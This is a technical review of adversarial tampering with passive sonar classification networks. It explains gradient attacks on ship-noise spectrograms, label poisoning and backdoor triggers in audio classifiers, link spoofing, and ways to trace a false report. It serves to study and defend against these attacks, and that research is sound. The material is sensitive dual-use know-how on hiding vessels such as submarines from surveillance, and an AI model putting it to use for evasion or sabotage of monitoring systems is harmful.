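# Adversarial tampering with a networked passive sonar classifier: attacks, defences and signs of compromise

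## How a hydrophone network classifies sound, and where it can be tampered with

Passive sonar listens for sound from ships, animals and other sources without sending out a pulse. Active sonar emits pulses and measures their echoes, but the pulses also reveal where the listener is. *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* (Aubard, Madureira and colleagues, 2024) therefore singles out passive sonar as the kind for covert surveillance.

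A hydrophone is an underwater microphone. A node consists of one or more hydrophones, a processor and a link to the rest of the network. A computer called the fusion centre combines the nodes' reports into one decision, for instance that a tanker has entered a bay. A classifier, now usually a neural network trained on labelled recordings, identifies the sound. Biologists run such systems to keep ships away from whales, a German water board has tried one in a drinking-water reservoir, and navies use networked sensors to track submarines.

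Adversarial tampering is deliberate interference that leads the network to a wrong decision. An attacker can play sound into the water, corrupt the recordings used to train the classifier, or falsify the reports that nodes send. Each method needs a different kind of access and leaves different traces. The access needed and the traces left depend on what happens to a sound between the ship and the operator's screen.

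### One ship's noise, from propeller to operator

Suppose a cargo ship passes three kilometres from a hydrophone. Its machinery and propeller make steady tones at low frequencies. Water flowing around the hull adds noise across the middle and high frequencies, and this noise shifts with the ship's speed, according to *Mitigation of multi-path propagation artefacts in acoustic targets with adaptive cepstral filtering* (2025). Classical models of ship noise also include modulation, a regular rise and fall in loudness.

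Sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres a second, so the noise arrives two seconds later. It also changes along the way, as *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (Omeke, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026) describes. Water absorbs high frequencies faster than low ones. In shallow water, echoes from the surface and the bottom can trail the direct sound by more than a tenth of a second. Other ships fill the band from 10 to 1,000 hertz near commercial routes, and snapping shrimp add loud clicks. The hydrophone records all of this together. *UA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for audio models on underwater sound, notes that public ship recordings combine the source with the effects of its path, so researchers cannot vary one without the other. A classifier trained on these recordings may well learn features of the site as well as those of the ship.

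The node's electronics turn the pressure at the hydrophone into a stream of numbers. In the reservoir network described in *Underwater Acoustic Networks for Security Risk Assessment in Public Drinking Water Reservoirs* (Stork, Wenzel and colleagues, 2021), five hydrophones each deliver 96,000 samples a second at 24 bits per sample. Software then computes a spectrogram, a picture of how the sound's power is spread over frequency and time. It cuts the stream into short overlapping windows and measures the strength of each frequency in each window. The windows become the columns of the picture and the frequencies its rows.

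Longer spectrogram windows separate tones better but blur their timing. Stork and colleagues use windows of 100 milliseconds, which separate frequencies 10 hertz apart. Each window overlaps the last by half, so a second of sound yields 20 columns. *Persistent near real-time passive acoustic monitoring for baleen whales* (Baumgartner, Bonnell and colleagues, 2019) describes a whale-monitoring buoy that samples sound 2,000 times a second. With windows of 512 samples, a spectrogram of that sound has columns 0.256 seconds long and rows 3.9 hertz apart.

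Each cell of the picture usually holds a value in decibels. Bassett, Van Dellen and Austin (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals*, write the conversion as ŝ = 10 log₁₀ |Fs|², where s is the received signal and F the windowed frequency analysis. Suppose a propeller tone has amplitude 100 in one cell and the background has amplitude 10 in a neighbouring cell, giving values of 40 and 20 decibels. If a second source adds amplitude 10 to both, exactly in step with the existing sound, the loud cell rises to 40.8 decibels and the quiet one to 26. An interfering source therefore alters the picture most where the ship is faint. The effect also depends on the added sound's timing at the hydrophone. If it arrived exactly out of step, it would lower the propeller tone only to 39.1 decibels but cancel the background altogether.

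The classifier takes the spectrogram, or a summary of it, and gives each class a score. These class scores usually add up to 1. For the cargo ship, they might be 0.55 for cargo, 0.35 for tanker, 0.07 for tug and 0.03 for passenger ship. The class with the highest score becomes the label.

Classifiers small enough to run on a node discard much of their input. In *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification*, Soti, Sone and colleagues (2026) cut recordings into five-second clips. For their simplest models, they kept only the mean and standard deviation of each of the spectrogram's 128 frequency rows, which reduced each clip from 60,800 numbers to 256. On ShipsEar, a public set of ship recordings, this raised one such model's test macro F1 from 0.964 to 0.988. Macro F1 is an average over the classes that counts both misses and false identifications, and a perfect score is 1. Tampering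 that only shuffles the spectrogram's columns leaves the 256 numbers unchanged, so a classifier given only those numbers cannot detect it, though a person looking at the spectrogram could notice that events are in the wrong order.

Scores near 1 also overstate how well these classifiers work. Soti and colleagues could not establish whether clips from the same ShipsEar recording appeared in both the training and test data. On DeepShip, another public dataset, they kept all clips from each recording on the same side of the split, and their best test score was 0.723. A network with 71 times as many parameters did no better in validation. Even a classifier that nobody has tampered with therefore makes many mistakes on new recordings, so one wrong label is weak evidence of an attack.

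The result must then be sent ashore. *A Comprehensive Survey on Underwater Acoustic Target Positioning and Tracking* (2025) describes the usual distributed arrangement, in which each node processes its own measurements and sends an estimate to the fusion centre, which computes a global estimate. The simplest rule for combining yes-or-no reports is a majority vote. Some designs also send results back to the nodes. The final stage is human review. The reservoir system analyses sound in six-second blocks, raises an alarm about six seconds after the event, and calls for human judgment when a sound fits no known class. An analyst reviewed the whale buoy's detections once a day.

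### What a node sends, and what evidence it leaves

The communication link often limits how much of this chain anyone ashore can see. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, so submerged nodes mostly send messages as sound. *Implementation and Testing of the JANUS Standard* (Sura, Pfetsch and colleagues, 2017) reports that JANUS, a NATO standard for such messages, carries up to about 150 bits a second with some of its standard settings. The table applies that rate to one five-second clip, assuming 16,000 samples a second at 16 bits each and four bytes per class score.

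| What the node sends | Size | Time at 150 bits a second | What someone can check later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sound | 1,280,000 bits | 2 hours 22 minutes | Everything: listen again, recompute the spectrogram, run another classifier |
| Four class scores | 128 bits | 0.9 seconds | How close the decision was, and whether scores drift over time |
| A ship's identity and the time | 64 bits | 0.4 seconds | Whether other nodes or a ship register agree |
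| One bit, target or no target | 1 bit | under 0.01 seconds | How often the node says yes, compared with its neighbours |

Sending raw sound over such a link is impractical. Omeke and colleagues say that acoustic modems draw 10 to 100 watts while transmitting, and that compact sensors have batteries of 10 to 100 watt-hours. Even at 10 watts, sending that single clip would use about 24 watt-hours. At 100 kilobits a second, the top of the range they give for acoustic links, five seconds of sound would still take 13 seconds to send.

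A JANUS message starts with a 64-bit header that takes 0.4 seconds to send, so a node saves less than a second by sending one bit instead of four scores. The fusion centre then loses the margin between the top two scores. The cargo ship above scored 0.55 for cargo and 0.35 for tanker, but an operator who sees only "cargo" cannot tell this from a score of 0.99.

The ship identifier that Altaf, Ali and colleagues (2026) describe in *ShipNN* takes in 32,000 samples a second and produces an 8-byte report, with four bytes for the ship's identity and four for the time. A radio sends the report from the surface only when the network detects a ship. The reservoir network avoids the limits of acoustic links because its hydrophones hang on cables. Its five channels, at 96,000 samples a second and 24 bits a sample, produce 11.5 megabits a second, which is more than any acoustic link in Omeke and colleagues'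 range could carry.

Baumgartner and colleagues chose a middle option. Their buoy sends pitch tracks, which record the frequency and loudness of each call over time. A cap of 8 kilobytes an hour, about 18 bits a second, limits satellite costs while still letting the analyst judge the shape of each call. The buoy records audio for 30 minutes of every hour and stores it on board until a ship recovers the mooring. When the researchers later compared the analyst's daily verdicts with that audio, they found no false detections for three whale species and nearly none for a fourth, but the verdicts had missed between 12 and 42 per cent of days with calls, depending on the species. The study measured accuracy in the absence of an attacker. The same comparison could test a suspect report, but only for the half of each hour that was recorded. The design is still in use. Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's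 *New York Bight Buoy NW* page lists a deployment outside New York Harbor on February 4, 2026.

### Six places to tamper

Each stage of the chain gives an attacker a possible way in. What is false afterwards, and what remains true, depends on the stage.

| Entry point | Access the attacker needs | What is false from there on | What remains true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound in the water | A sound source within range of the hydrophone | Recording, spectrogram, scores, message, fused decision | The node's workings: it reports what it received |
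| Sensor hardware | Usually hands on the hydrophone, its cable or its electronics | Recording and everything after it | The sound in the water; recordings at other nodes |
| Training data | Ability to change recordings, labels or model files before they reach the nodes | Scores for some or all sounds, at every node that runs the model, then messages and decision | The recordings that nodes make |
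| Node's software | Control of the node's processor | Any result the attacker chooses, possibly the stored recording too | The sound in the water; other nodes' reports |
| Message link | A transmitter within range of the receiver, or a position on the route | What the fusion centre receives, then its decision | The node's own log and recording |
| Fusion centre | Control of the computer ashore or its network | The decision and the operator's display; the nodes' settings too if results go back to them | The nodes' logs and recordings |

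Playing sound into the water is the attack that requires the least access to the system. *A Survey of Wireless Sensing Security from a Role-Based View* (2024) distinguishes three ways to do this. Jamming overwhelms the receiver with a strong signal, spoofing feeds it a fabricated one, and an adversarial attack adds an adversarial perturbation, which is a small change to an input calculated to make a classifier err.

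A sonar classifier's input is whatever sound reaches the hydrophone, so a second source can add to it without touching the ship. Altaf and colleagues' description of ship sounds as "practically tamper-resistant" therefore does not extend to the classifier. They were comparing ship sounds with the Automatic Identification System, the transponder by which a ship broadcasts its name and position. That comparison is reasonable, because a captain can switch off a transponder more easily than stop the propeller.

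*NoiSense* (2017), a paper on industrial plants, gives the fullest list of attacks on sensor hardware, including swapping a sensor for a malicious one, feeding the controller measurements from another process, and saturating the sensor so that it returns a constant value. These three attacks require physical access to the equipment. At sea, an attacker would need a diver, a vehicle or a boat, unless they reached the instrument before deployment. The paper also describes non-invasive spoofing, in which the attacker disturbs only the sensor's surroundings. For a hydrophone, this means introducing sound into the water.

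Training usually happens far from the hydrophones. Stork and colleagues send stored recordings to a computing cluster at another site and install the finished models at the dam. Corrupting the data or the model at the cluster is called poisoning, and a successful attack affects every node that receives the model. Their design also calls for frequent updates from newly acquired data, so an attacker could reach the training data through the water as well. A sound played near the hydrophones could later become a training example if nobody screens it.

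The message link is open because anyone with an underwater transmitter can use the same water. *A data-flow oriented software architecture for heterogeneous marine data streams* (2024) lists message capture, routing attacks and the blocking of links between nodes as threats. It adds that security methods from land networks do not transfer easily, because they enlarge every message. *Authentication by Location Tracking in Underwater Acoustic Networks* (2024) assumes an impostor who transmits more loudly than the real node or waits until it is silent, and who keeps a minimum distance from it to avoid detection.

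### Goals, access and knowledge

An attacker may want to hide a target, invent one, change its class, or destroy trust in the network. Hiding a target means lowering the detection probability, which is how often a node reports a target when one is present. Inventing a target means raising the false alarm probability, which is how often a node reports a target when none is there. *Improving Underwater Acoustic Classification Through Learnable Gabor Filter Convolution and Attention Mechanisms* (2025) lists the consequences of ordinary errors of this kind as false alarms and missed threats in defence, and wrong population counts in conservation, which can lead to bad management.

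A network's settings make some of an attacker's goals easier to achieve than others. Baumgartner and colleagues wanted few false detections, so they told their analyst to score a whale as detected only on strong evidence, and the analyst missed some days when whales were present. Any network tuned this way is harder to fool with an invented target, but a real one is easier to hide from it.

Changing a ship's class hides it only partly, because the operator still sees a ship, but of the wrong type. An attack is targeted if the attacker chooses the false class and untargeted if any error will do. An attacker can also destroy trust in the system without causing a particular error. If there are enough false alarms, or enough jammed nodes go silent, operators stop acting on the system's reports.

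NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning in a similar way. It calls hiding, inventing and relabelling integrity violations, because they change the output to suit the attacker. Jamming a network until it is useless is an availability breakdown. The third category, privacy compromise, covers the theft of information about a model or its training data. This theft doesn't change the network's decisions, but an attacker can use the information to prepare a later attack on them.

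Bassett and colleagues also distinguish between logical and physical access. An attacker with logical access can change data inside the system directly, for instance by editing a spectrogram on its way to the classifier. An attacker with physical access can influence the data only through the sensor's surroundings, in this case by making sound in the water. They give the example of a submarine that tries to pass a listening station while a separate device emits an interfering signal. The device cannot set individual cells of the spectrogram, because its sound has to travel through the water and mix with the submarine's. It is also limited to frequencies that a real loudspeaker can produce. An attacker with only physical access is therefore weaker, and an attack that works on stored spectrograms may fail at sea.

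Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model and can compute which changes to the input raise the classifier's error fastest. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals but may be able to submit inputs and see the classifier's outputs. NIST places grey-box attacks between these two, where the attacker knows, for example, the architecture but not the trained values.

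NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical, since they work through interfaces open to ordinary users. That reasoning applies better to an online image service than to a sonar network, whose outputs an outsider seldom sees. An attacker can instead train a substitute model, craft the attack on it, and hope it carries over to the real one. Public ship recordings and published classifier code, such as that of *ShipNN*, make a plausible substitute easier to build. White-box tests are still the right starting point for a defender because they measure the worst case, but their success rates are a poor guide to what an outsider could achieve.

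### False input and false output

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Attack Detection in Sensor Network Target Localization Systems with Quantized Data*, put the whole range of tampering at a sensor into one expression. A healthy sensor takes a measurement s, compares it with a threshold, and sends one bit, Q(s). Under attack, the fusion centre receives

ũ = h(Q̃(g(s))).

The function g is any change to what reaches the sensor. Zhang and colleagues call this spoofing, a wider use of the word than the one above. Q̃ is the sensor's processing after someone has altered its hardware or software. The function h is a change to the bit on its way to the fusion centre, known as a man-in-the-middle attack. An attacker may use one of these or all three. *Functional Forms of Optimum Spoofing Attacks for Vector Parameter Estimation* (2016) also separates changes to what sensors measure from changes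 to what they send, and mentions sonar among the systems for which researchers have considered spoofing.

The function g gives a node false input, which an honest node then reports truthfully. Q̃ and h give false output. The clearest case is a Byzantine node, which an adversary controls and which may send any report, true or false. For example, it can detect a submarine and report an empty sea. A poisoned classifier also gives false output, because it mislabels an accurate recording, even though no adversary controls the node.

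Tampering with the sound in the water and tampering with the link can look identical at the fusion centre. Suppose no ship is near and background noise pushes a node over its threshold in 20 of 100 samples. An attacker with a loudspeaker could raise that to 40. An attacker on the link could produce the same count without adding any sound, by turning a quarter of the 80 zeros into ones. If the ones are scattered in the same way, the fusion centre cannot tell from that node's bits whether the sea was noisy or the message was falsified. Zhang and colleagues describe both attacks by the shift in how often a zero arrives, and their method for finding attacked sensors works from the effect of that shift, whatever its cause.

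Many other checks guard against either false sound or false reports, but not both. A cryptographic tag on each message can expose an impostor on the link, but it does not detect a report of false sound, because the right node sent it and nobody changed it. It also does not detect false reports from a Byzantine node that holds valid keys. A classifier hardened against adversarial perturbations may resist false sound, but it does not stop someone from changing the reported bit afterwards. Comparing reports from neighbouring nodes can catch either kind of tampering while only one node is affected. It is less effective when one loud source misleads several honest nodes in the same way, or when several Byzantine nodes send matching reports.

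To find where a false report originated, an investigator can run the stored audio through a trusted copy of the classifier and compare the result with the report that the fusion centre received. If they match, any falsehood entered at or before the hydrophone. If they differ, the fault lies later, in the software, the model or the link. The copy must have been trained on clean data, since a copy of a poisoned model repeats its errors, and the test fails if the attacker could also rewrite the recording. The check can also be slow. Baumgartner and colleagues moored their first buoy in March 2015 and recovered it in March 2016, so an investigator would have had to wait a year to check a false report from its first week.

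## Experiments on recorded ship noise: altered spectrograms and poisoned training data

Running stored audio through a trusted copy of the classifier exposes a false report only if the classifier is usually right. Attack experiments also depend on the classifier being usually right, because an attack's effect is the difference between the classifier's errors with and without the attack.

Most experiments on ship noise use two public datasets, ShipsEar and DeepShip. The smaller, ShipsEar, has 90 recordings, from 15 seconds to 10 minutes long, made along the Atlantic coast of northwest Spain in autumn 2012 and summer 2013, according to *Modulation Feature Enhancement with a Multi-Stage Attention Network for Underwater Acoustic Target* (2026). DeepShip has 609 readable recordings of 265 ships, about 47 hours in all, from hydrophones that Ocean Networks Canada, a research organisation, keeps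 in the Strait of Georgia.

### Scores without an attacker

Soti and colleagues obtained a best macro F1 of 0.9918 on ShipsEar, using the split supplied with their copy of the data, and 0.7226 on DeepShip, using a recording-level split. A recording-level split keeps all clips from one recording in the same subset.

To compute macro F1, researchers first score each class separately:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

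TP is the number of clips the model correctly assigned to a class, FP is the number it wrongly assigned to that class, and FN is the number of clips from that class that it assigned to another. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the classes' F1 scores, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. If a test set has 90 cargo clips and 10 tug clips, a model that labels every clip "cargo" has an accuracy of 0.90. Its F1 is 180/190, or 0.95, for cargo and 0 for tugs, so its macro F1 is 0.47.

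Most of the gap between 0.99 and 0.72 probably comes from how the clips were divided. A ten-minute recording yields 120 five-second clips. If a researcher shuffles them and keeps 70 per cent for training, about 84 go into the training set and 36 into the test set. Each test clip is then nearly identical to some training clips, which capture the same ship at the same speed in the same water. A model can score well by recognising the recording, without learning what tugs have in common.

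Soti and colleagues' processed copy of ShipsEar no longer showed which recording each clip came from, but the original recordings are numbered, and *DEMONet* (2024) publishes a split by number. For example, it assigns three of the five roll-on/roll-off ferry recordings (18, 19 and 58) to training and the other two (20 and 78) to testing. Soti and colleagues cite one group, Yan and colleagues, that did keep ShipsEar recordings separate between training and testing. In that group's tests, the standard network ResNet18 reached 64 per cent accuracy and the group's own method reached 70 per cent.

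Even a recording-level split can put the same ship in both the training and test sets, because DeepShip has more than two recordings per ship on average. Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this overlap in *UniqueShip*. For each of three datasets from the same Canadian hydrophones, they trained the same network on random splits and on splits that kept each ship in only one set.

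| Dataset | Ships | F1, random split | F1, ships kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepShip | 265 | 0.700 | 0.563 |
| VTUAD | 93 | 0.888 | 0.279 |
| UniqueShip, five classes | 3,175 | 0.826 | 0.656 |

For DeepShip, the random split shuffled whole files, much like a recording-level split, and the resulting 0.700 is close to Soti and colleagues' 0.7226. A classifier will therefore probably do worse on unfamiliar ships than their figure suggests. The collapse on VTUAD somewhat exaggerates the problem, because that version of the dataset contains only five tankers and nine passenger ships, so the result depends heavily on which ships are in the test set.

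Hashemi and colleagues also found that some ships are consistently harder to classify than others. A second model, given only a ship's identity and draught, predicted whether the classifier would label a clip correctly. Its predictions were right 77 per cent of the time, against 62 per cent for always guessing that the classifier would be correct. If an operator sees the same ship mislabelled week after week, the cause may be that the ship is hard to classify rather than tampering.

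### How a gradient attack finds its perturbation

A neural network is trained to reduce its loss, L, a number that grows as the network's scores move away from the correct label. During training, software calculates how L would respond to a small change in each of the network's internal weights. The same method can calculate how L would respond to a small change in each number of the input. These rates of change form the gradient, written ∇ₓL, and an attacker who has it knows whether to raise or lower each cell of a spectrogram to increase L.

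The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published in 2014, makes one such nudge:

x̂ = x + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y)).

Here x is the spectrogram, f the classifier, y the correct label and α the size of the change. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so the value of every cell with a nonzero slope rises or falls by exactly α.

For example, a classifier might have just two inputs, the level of a low tone, x₁, and the level of a band of hiss, x₂. It computes z = 2x₁ − 3x₂ and labels the ship "cargo" if z is positive and "tanker" if it is negative. The probability it gives to cargo is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A cargo ship produces x = (0.6, 0.3), so z = 0.3, p = 0.57, and the label is correct. The loss is −ln p, and its gradient is −(1 − p) times the weights (2, −3), or about (−0.85, 1.28). The attacker shifts each input by α = 0.1 in the direction of the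 gradient's sign, which lowers the tone to 0.5 and raises the hiss to 0.4. Then z = 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2, p falls to 0.45, and the label changes to "tanker".

The score dropped by α times the sum of the weights' sizes, 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5. Tiny changes are effective on a real spectrogram because it has far more than two numbers. Suppose a classifier of the same simple kind had 65,536 inputs, each with a weight of size 0.01. Changing every input by 0.01 in the harmful direction would move the score by 6.6. Random noise of the same size, up in some cells and down in others, would typically move it by about 0.03, because most of the changes cancel. A classifier can therefore cope well with ordinary sea noise and still fail against a calculated perturbation of the same strength.

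Real networks are not straight-line formulas, and one large nudge can overshoot. Projected gradient descent, in the form that Madry and colleagues published in 2017, takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y))].

If a value differs from the original by more than a limit δ, the operator Π resets it to the nearest edge of the allowed range.

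For the same clip, (0.6, 0.3), a classifier with the curved score z = 20(x₁ − 0.56)² + x₂ − 0.25 starts at z = 0.082. The single-step method with α = 0.1 lowers both inputs to (0.5, 0.2), where z is 0.022. The label is still "cargo" because x₁ has passed the curve's minimum at 0.56 and the squared term has risen again. With two steps of 0.05, the first reaches (0.55, 0.25), where z is 0.002. The slope for x₁ has now reversed, so the second step raises x₁ and lowers x₂, reaching (0.60, 0.20). There z is −0.018, and the classifier labels the clip "tanker". Neither method moves either input more than 0.1 from its starting value.

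*A Speculative GLRT-Backed Approach for Robust Deep Learning-Based Array Processing* (2025) applies both methods to classifiers that find a signal's direction from an array of sensors, and likewise divides a fixed budget into equal steps. Both methods require the gradient, so the attacker needs the model itself or a convincing substitute.

### The 2023 attack on ship spectrograms

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2023) describe *Adversarial Attacks in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition with Deep Learning Models* as the first study to attack this kind of classifier. They cut recordings from ShipsEar and DeepShip into five-second clips, used 70 per cent for training, and turned each clip into a 512-by-128-cell mel spectrogram, which gives low frequencies finer resolution than high ones.

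They ran white-box, untargeted attacks on four networks. ResNet18 and DenseNet169 are convolutional networks, which build their answer from small patches of the picture. STM and UATRT are Transformers, which compare all parts of the picture with one another.

Without an attack, all four networks exceeded 90 per cent accuracy on ShipsEar and reached about 78 per cent or more on DeepShip. The study's detailed results cover ShipsEar only. Each entry pairs a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, which compares the power of the spectrogram with that of the perturbation, with the accuracy that remained. These are the accuracies, in per cent:

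| Method and α | ResNet18 | DenseNet169 | STM | UATRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, 0.01 | 84.5 | 67.9 | 31.6 | 15.9 |
| One step, 0.02 | 62.4 | 36.3 | 24.9 | 0.5 |
| One step, 0.03 | 38.3 | 20.3 | 22.4 | 0 |
| One step, 0.06 | 13.2 | 5.5 | 20.1 | 0 |
| Several steps, 0.01 | 83.8 | 53.1 | 23.3 | 8.1 |
| Several steps, 0.02 | 53.6 | 12.0 | 21.2 | 0 |
| Several steps, 0.03 | 25.4 | 5.1 | 19.9 | 0 |
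| Several steps, 0.06 | 6.9 | 2.8 | 18.7 | 0 |

Giving the same answer for every clip would score between 18 and 22 per cent on this test set, depending on the class chosen. STM levels off in that range, as if it no longer distinguished the classes. The other three fall well below it, so the perturbation steers them away from the right answer nearly every time. UATRT, the most accurate of the four without an attack, fails first. On DeepShip, the multi-step method reduced the accuracy of every network except STM to nearly zero.

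On DeepShip, the attacks caused many tankers to be misclassified as cargo ships. Hashemi and colleagues found that their classifier confuses those two classes more than any others even without an attack. Untargeted attacks seem to push clips across the nearest class boundary, so the resulting errors can resemble a classifier's ordinary mistakes. An operator who saw a run of tankers labelled as cargo ships could not tell from this alone whether the classifier was under attack.

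Heat maps of what each network relied on give another reason for caution about the clean scores, because they show that DenseNet used features of the background noise. The 70/30 split was by clip, so a network could use a recording's background to recognise it again in the test set. Part of the fall from 90 per cent is therefore due to a clean score higher than the network would have reached on unfamiliar recordings. It is unknown whether the same networks would be more or less fragile if the data were split by recording.

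### Does rescaling the spectrogram protect it?

Before training, researchers usually shift and rescale spectrogram values to a standard spread. Feng and colleagues tried standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, and report that a value of 1 can make a classifier more robust. They attribute this to the narrower spread amplifying high-frequency perturbations.

A simpler explanation is that they kept α the same while shrinking the signal. Halving both inputs in the two-feature example to (0.3, 0.15) and doubling the weights to (4, −6) leaves the classifier's answers unchanged, with z = 0.3 for the cargo ship. A perturbation of 0.1 now lowers z by 1.0 instead of 0.5 because it is twice as large relative to the signal, not because the classifier is weaker. A fair test would compare α at a standard deviation of 0.5 with 2α at a standard deviation of 1.

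Rescaling does not explain all the results. When the input was mel-frequency cepstral coefficients instead, STM did better at a standard deviation of 0.5 once α passed 0.025. Networks trained on differently scaled data also end up with different weights. The finding is of little use to a defender, though, because an attacker at sea adds sound before the software rescales anything, so any fixed rescaling shrinks or stretches the ship's noise and the interference together.

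The same mismatch affects the comparison of the four networks. The convolutional networks received spectrograms with a standard deviation of 1 and the Transformers received spectrograms with a standard deviation of 0.5, so an α of 0.01 for a Transformer corresponds roughly to 0.02 for a convolutional network. After this adjustment, the convolutional networks still score higher under the single-step method, at 62.4 and 36.3 per cent against 31.6 and 15.9. Under the multi-step method, ResNet still leads at 53.6 per cent, but DenseNet's 12.0 per cent is below STM's 23.3. The study's conclusion that convolutional networks are more robust to small perturbations therefore holds clearly only for ResNet.

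Feng and colleagues also found cepstral coefficients more robust than mel spectrograms, especially for α below 0.04. These coefficients summarise the overall shape of each spectrogram column, and this compression may well weaken a perturbation. But changing a coefficient by 0.01 doesn't alter the sound by the same amount as changing a spectrogram cell by 0.01, so this comparison also needs a common measure of perturbation size.

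The single-step method changes every cell of the spectrogram by α, so the power of the perturbation grows with α squared, and raising α from 0.01 to 0.06 should lower the signal-to-noise ratio by 15.6 decibels. For ResNet, the reported ratio falls by only 7.6 decibels, from 22.6 to 15.0. Something else must enter the calculation, but the paper does not explain what. The paper reports no listening test, and its claim that people could not hear the changes is based on these ratios and on how the altered spectrograms look.

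### From a changed picture to a changed sound

Feng and colleagues' attacker has what Bassett and colleagues call logical access. Someone with that much control over a node could usually change the label directly and more easily, so the result is more useful as a measure of how small a change to the input makes the classifier err. An attacker outside the system can only influence the classifier through sound in the water.

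Even with a perfect loudspeaker beside the hydrophone, an attacker might be unable to produce the altered spectrogram. Because the windows overlap, neighbouring columns cover some of the same sound, and a real change to that sound alters both. The gradient methods treat each cell as independent, so they can produce a spectrogram that no waveform would generate. Feng and colleagues also left out the step that keeps altered values within a valid range, reasoning that a spectrogram holds spectral power rather than pixel values.

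An attacker can avoid this difficulty by calculating the perturbation on the waveform, so that the result is already a sound. In *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations*, Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues (2019) did this for networks that take raw audio as input, though these networks did not classify ships. They looked for a single perturbation that would mislead a network on many clips. It succeeded in more than 85.0 per cent of targeted attempts and 83.1 per cent of untargeted ones. A universal perturbation suits an attacker who does not know exactly what the hydrophone will pick up, and Bassett and colleagues call it a promising next step for their underwater work.

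No new attack on recorded ship noise seems to have followed in 2025 or 2026. In a 2024 review of deep learning for sonar, Aubard and colleagues noted a general lack of research on robustness. Omeke and colleagues still treat the subject as a research direction in 2026, and observe that adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked examples, needs realistic examples that are hard to produce for underwater sound. The baseline has changed since 2023. Soti and colleagues and Hashemi and colleagues both published results in September 2026 that make the earlier attack's 90 per cent starting point look too high for a classifier working among unfamiliar ships.

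### Poisoning with wrong labels

Unlike the gradient attacks, which alter only the model's input, poisoning changes the model itself, so the attacker can be absent when the damage appears. The simplest method is to mislabel unaltered recordings, for example by marking submarines as fishing boats, so that the model learns to make the same mistake.

The most detailed experiment on sound concerns road traffic. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2026) used about 9,600 clips of single vehicles passing junctions in Melbourne and trained a small network to distinguish six kinds of vehicle. He relabelled 48 truck clips as cars, half a per cent of the dataset. Across three training runs, the poisoned network classified an average of 95.7 per cent of the trucks in the test set as cars. Its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6 per cent.

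The half per cent figure understates the size of the intervention. Trucks were the class under attack, and the 48 wrong labels affected roughly a quarter of the 182 or so truck clips available for training. The clean network was also weak. Cars make up 84.4 per cent of the clips, so a model that always answered "car" would have scored only three points lower.

Some of the figures are also inconsistent. Trucks make up 2.7 per cent of the data. If the clean network had recognised them, misclassifying 95.7 per cent of them should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points, but the reported drop is zero. At the highest poisoning rate, Dahme reports 192 relabelled trucks, more than the training set contained. The experiment makes it plausible that relabelling a few dozen examples can stop a network recognising a small class, but it would have to be repeated to establish the exact success rate.

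The arithmetic behind the attack's invisibility is sounder. If a class makes up a share β of the test data and the attack harms no other class, overall accuracy can fall by at most β. In a sonar test set with one submarine clip in every hundred, a model that misses every submarine loses at most one point of accuracy, which is easy to mistake for the variation between two training runs. An organisation that monitors only accuracy could therefore miss the loss of the class it built the network to find. Macro F1 is far more sensitive. With six classes, reducing one class from a perfect score to zero lowers macro F1 by at least 0.17.

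Ship datasets contain many classes small enough to poison with a few wrong labels. The 2026 modulation study trained on 1,765 ShipsEar clips, of which only 25 were trawlers. Poisoning a quarter of the trawlers, as Dahme did with trucks, would take six or seven wrong labels, or 0.4 per cent of the training set. Ship labels also usually apply to whole recordings, so one wrong entry for a ten-minute recording mislabels all 120 of its clips.

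The source of the labels is another weakness. Hashemi and colleagues take each ship's class from the Automatic Identification System, so a ship that broadcasts a false type can enter the training data under the wrong label without anyone breaking into a computer. Accidental errors already get in. The group discarded all stretches of supposed background noise longer than 22 hours after finding that many ships had passed during them. Poisoned labels in a dataset like this would be mixed with ordinary errors, and a network that retrains on what it records at sea would have to screen for both.

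### Hidden triggers

Wrong labels in the training data make the model consistently worse at recognising the affected class, so a careful test of each class can reveal them. A hidden trigger, also called a backdoor, is harder to find. The attacker adds a particular sound to some training clips and gives those clips a false label, so the model learns to connect the two. The model then behaves normally unless a recording contains that sound, in which case it outputs the false label.

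*Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026) uses a typical set-up, taken from an evaluation programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. The classifier recognises spoken words. The attacker adds a clap, at a tenth of its normal volume, to the start of 10 per cent of the clips in a class of miscellaneous words, and labels them "left". The attack success rate is the share of clips from that class that the model classifies as "left" when the clap is added. An effective backdoor combines a high success rate with high accuracy on clips without the clap.

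Dahme also tested a trigger, a small white square in the corner of each poisoned truck spectrogram. The poisoned network classified 94.87 per cent of trucks as cars, with or without the square. The false labels had already caused these errors, so the trigger had no further effect. The test is therefore a second demonstration of wrong labels and doesn't show a working backdoor. It does suggest that backdoors are difficult to hide in very small classes, where even a few poisoned clips are a large share of the training examples.

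*Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning* (2026) tested four speech models with different shares of the training data poisoned. Larger shares made the trigger more reliable but lowered accuracy on clean clips, sharply at the highest levels, which made the attack easier to notice. Moderate shares already gave strong results.

A backdoor trigger can be a natural sound. *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models* (2026) uses rain, whistles and bird calls, each lasting a fifth of a second in a one-second clip. The underwater equivalents would be shrimp clicks or whale calls, which would not surprise an analyst listening to a recording. However, sounds this common would also trigger the backdoor when the attacker did not intend it. Over months of monitoring, errors that recur with a particular natural sound might reveal the attack.

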